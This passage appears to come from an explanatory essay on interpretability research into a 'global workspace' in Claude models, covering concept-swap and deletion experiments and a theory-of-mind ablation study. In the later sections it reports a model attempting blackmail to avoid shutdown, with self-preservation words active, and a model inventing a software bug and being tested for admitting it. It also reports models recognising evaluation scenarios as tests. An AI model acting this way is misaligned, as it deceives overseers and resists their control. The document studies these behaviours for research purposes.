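To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. In Claude's middle layers, "spider" is among the most active J-space vectors. When the researchers swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the stream unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

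Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap led to the answer that fit the substituted concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42 reached the top of the J-space before the answer, 49.

Gurnee and colleagues computed vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space readings at their original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space.

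Different computations can also use the same vector. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to fit China. This is direct evidence of shared computation, but the sharing has limits. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with small numbers, although doubling its strength helped in some categories.

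Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

### Deleting the workspace

To test what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues deleted its contents. At every token, in each layer of a chosen band, they found the ten most active J-space vectors and set the stream's projection onto each to zero. They spared any vector whose token was among the intact model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that the cut would affect reasoning more than the choice of the next word. The light, medium and heavy versions of the cut differed in how many layers they covered. The results on fourteen tasks fell into three groups:

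| Effect of the cut | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| A fall to well below the score of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Factual questions with several steps, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions, summaries, translation, sonnets |
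| Much smaller if the model wrote out its reasoning | Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), tested with and without written steps |

The heavy cut reduced accuracy on a controlled set of multi-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Any damage may disrupt harder tasks more, so this drop alone doesn't show that they need the J-space. The exchange experiments are better evidence, because general damage would not change the model's answer from a spider's eight legs to an ant's six.

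MMLU scores barely changed after a removal that nearly eliminated the model's ability to reason through several steps without writing them down. An unchanged MMLU score after the removal of a fear or refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that reasoning survived. Letting the model write out its reasoning can also hide a loss, as it did in Kaplan's experiments, because the model can read its intermediate steps from its own text instead of holding them internally.

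Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that Claude without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This claim is broader than the evidence, because the fourteen tasks did not test theory of mind and tested planning only through sonnets.

In a separate experiment, the model read a sentence that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a country *not* described. Deleting the vector for "France" in the early part of the workspace hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by answering "France". The model apparently needs to represent a concept to avoid it deliberately. A model without "fear" in its workspace might therefore be worse at obeying an instruction not to mention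 fear.

### Commentary and replications

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They say a conscious machine would need two functions. One is *global availability*, meaning that many processes can use a piece of information. The other is *self-monitoring*, meaning that the system gathers information about itself and uses it in its reasoning. They think the J-space clearly provides global availability and shows preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

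They also list differences from the human brain. A transformer lacks the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Its workspace seems to hold more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but many of the 25 active words are aspects of one idea. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about six words from a list of unrelated words were present in the workspace at any point, and only one or two in a single layer.

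The commentary led to new experiments. In one, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of words between them. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that deleting the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. If these results hold, the workspace helps the model carry information across a delay, which long tasks often require.

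Anthropic invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), and Dehaene and Naccache discussed the original work with one of its lead researchers while it was still changing. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, provides more independent evidence in his contribution to the commentary, which replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

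An informal replication tested five small open models on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. In two GPT-2 models from 2019, swapping the intermediate concept changed none of 22 answers, although the concept was readable in 13 of those cases. In three Qwen3 models from 2025, the swap changed between 38% and 49% of answers, and the highest figure came from a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. These percentages rest on only 8 to 37 questions each, but they suggest that a model can have a workspace without being large or trained as an assistant.

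### Keeping one kind of content out

Deleting the workspace is very different from keeping emotions out of it. The J-space cut removes whichever ten vectors are most active, so it nearly always removes concepts the model is using. A cut aimed at emotion words would remove nothing from the spider question unless one of those words was active. It could do more damage when the model has to infer that a character is frightened before predicting what the character will do. The damage from removing affect would then depend on how often affect is an intermediate step.

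In the first of two experiments that removed particular kinds of content, Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario and deleted the vectors for 28 words and fragments connected with being tested, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 to 13 in 180. In most of the remaining cases, the model still reasoned about the ethics and refused. The deletion evidently left it able to reason about the scenario but changed one of the considerations that influenced its decision.

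The second experiment used a version of Haiku 4.5 that the researchers had trained to explain ethical principles when somebody interrupted a task. After this training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more active in its J-space during uninterrupted tasks, and its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug. Deleting the vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same deletion left the original model's score at 0.25, so it did not make models dishonest in general.

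Both experiments show that a developer can remove one kind of content and leave the workspace running, but they measured the behaviour connected with that content and did not repeat the fourteen tasks. The most useful experiment on emotions would delete only the vectors for emotion words, then run those tasks and theory-of-mind tests.

Such a cut would leave most of the model's representation of emotion in place. In one test, the J-space held only 6% to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's vector, and the model could still classify sentiment without the contents of its J-space. Whether that would be enough depends on the purpose. According to Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. If they are right, keeping negative feelings out of the workspace might be enough to prevent suffering. Stopping the model from representing those feelings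 at all would require removing far more.

Stronger evidence suggests that the workspace can exist without one kind of self-related content, the Assistant's point of view. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the assistant later trained from it. Both read the Tylenol message with the life-threatening dose. Partway through the message, the assistant's J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels". The base model therefore had a working J-space without the Assistant's reactions. Removing those reactions from a finished assistant might still cause harm, because later training may have made other abilities depend on them.

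By contrast, a model's descriptions of its own experience and of other people's do seem to use shared machinery. When the researchers deleted the J-space contents in the first third of the workspace layers, three Claude models used flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own experience and that of a person waiting by the phone for dreaded news. Other changes of the same size had little effect on either description. The models' short stories got only slightly worse, so the flatter language was not a sign of generally poor writing. A developer who used this deletion to stop a model from describing its own feelings would also weaken its descriptions of other people's.

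Introspection may rely on shared parts too. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at copying J-space content from one token to another. With these heads switched off, the model reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate. In ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But a model can lose reasoning ability even if its next-token predictions on ordinary text change little, and these heads also carry content that the model could use for other purposes. Intervening on the gate features described earlier might suppress introspective reports more selectively.

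### Choosing a word in advance

Rhyming verse is a simple test of planning, because a writer can choose the last word first and then lead up to it. Sonnet 4.5 continued the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, its J-space already contained "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" there, the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the model was using the planned ending to choose the words before it.

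This is direct evidence that planning and silent reasoning use the same kind of representation. But the exchange changed a planned word, not an emotion or anything about the model itself, so it does not suggest that planning a rhyme needs emotional or self-related features.

Another of their experiments connects emotion more closely to planning. The model read a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, then read that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to decide silently whether to repeat its choice or switch. After a happy outcome, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" and the model chose A, while after a sad one it contained words such as "switch" and the model chose B. Swapping these strategies between the two prompts reversed the choice in both directions.

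The strategy therefore controls the choice, and the reported feeling determines the strategy. But the researchers exchanged "repeat" and "switch", not "happy" and "sad". The model might have used a valence feature to get from the feeling to the strategy, or it might have applied a simple rule to the words in the prompt. Exchanging or deleting the emotional content while leaving the strategies alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

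Emotional and self-related words also appear in the J-space around less artificial decisions. "Panic" was active when Claude Opus 4.6, having failed to find a software bug, decided to invent one. In the blackmail scenario, "survival", "self" and "preservation" became active as Sonnet 4.5 read that it would be shut down. These correlations fit the finding that steering with "desperate" makes blackmail and cheating more common, but they do not show that the model needs such features to form a plan.

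### Units selected for theory of mind

The J-space experiments provide little evidence about theory of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether theory of mind shares machinery with *pragmatic* understanding, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint.

Across 48 open models, accuracy on theory of mind tests had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on pragmatics tests, and predicted it better than scores on basic language tests did. This doesn't establish that the two abilities share a mechanism, because better training could have improved two separate ones.

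To get causal evidence, the researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave 20 models pairs of contrasting tasks and recorded the activity of each *unit*, one coordinate of a layer's output. In one task, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to predict where he will look. The control story involves outdated information that isn't anyone's belief, such as a printed bus schedule that is no longer correct. The researchers then set to zero the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of task, up to 1% of all units. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activity hardly differed.

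They used eight selections of units, based on four sets of stories. The paper reports the effects as regression coefficients. If these are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this kind of regression, a score of 70% would change as follows, with the result for the control units in brackets:

| How they selected the units | Theory of mind | Pragmatics | Basic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight selections | 65% (66%) | 63% (65%) | 67% |
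| Stories about beliefs in money games | 56% (68%) | 57% (68%) | 62% |
| Stories about false beliefs and desires | 62% (69%) | 61% (66%) | 66% |

On average, setting the selected units to zero reduced performance only slightly more than setting the control units to zero. About three quarters of the drop was therefore not specific to theory of mind, and may have come from setting any units to zero. The extra drop was statistically credible for both theory of mind and pragmatics, but it came mainly from the two sets of stories shown separately in the table. With those sets, the two abilities fell together by clearly more than under the control, which is evidence that they share some computation.

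The shared part may not be specifically social. The drop in pragmatics was not credibly larger than the drop in basic language. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on analogies and *entity tracking* (remembering which objects are in which boxes). For most selections, entity tracking dropped more than anything else tested, including pragmatics and theory of mind. Analogies dropped less or showed no consistent pattern. A model that loses track of where the keys are can't predict where Tom will look for them, even if its ability to represent beliefs is intact.

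The method is also coarse, because zeroing a unit removes a little of many features at once. Zeroing the units from the money games did the most damage, and those stories involve emotions as well as beliefs and desires. In one, a player frowns and rejects an offer that seems unfair. The experiment did not separate units that respond to the player's anger from those that respond to the player's beliefs, so it can't show whether theory of mind depends on affect features. A more precise test would compare stories in which two characters have the same beliefs but different feelings, remove the directions that distinguish them, and then ask the model where Tom will look for his keys.
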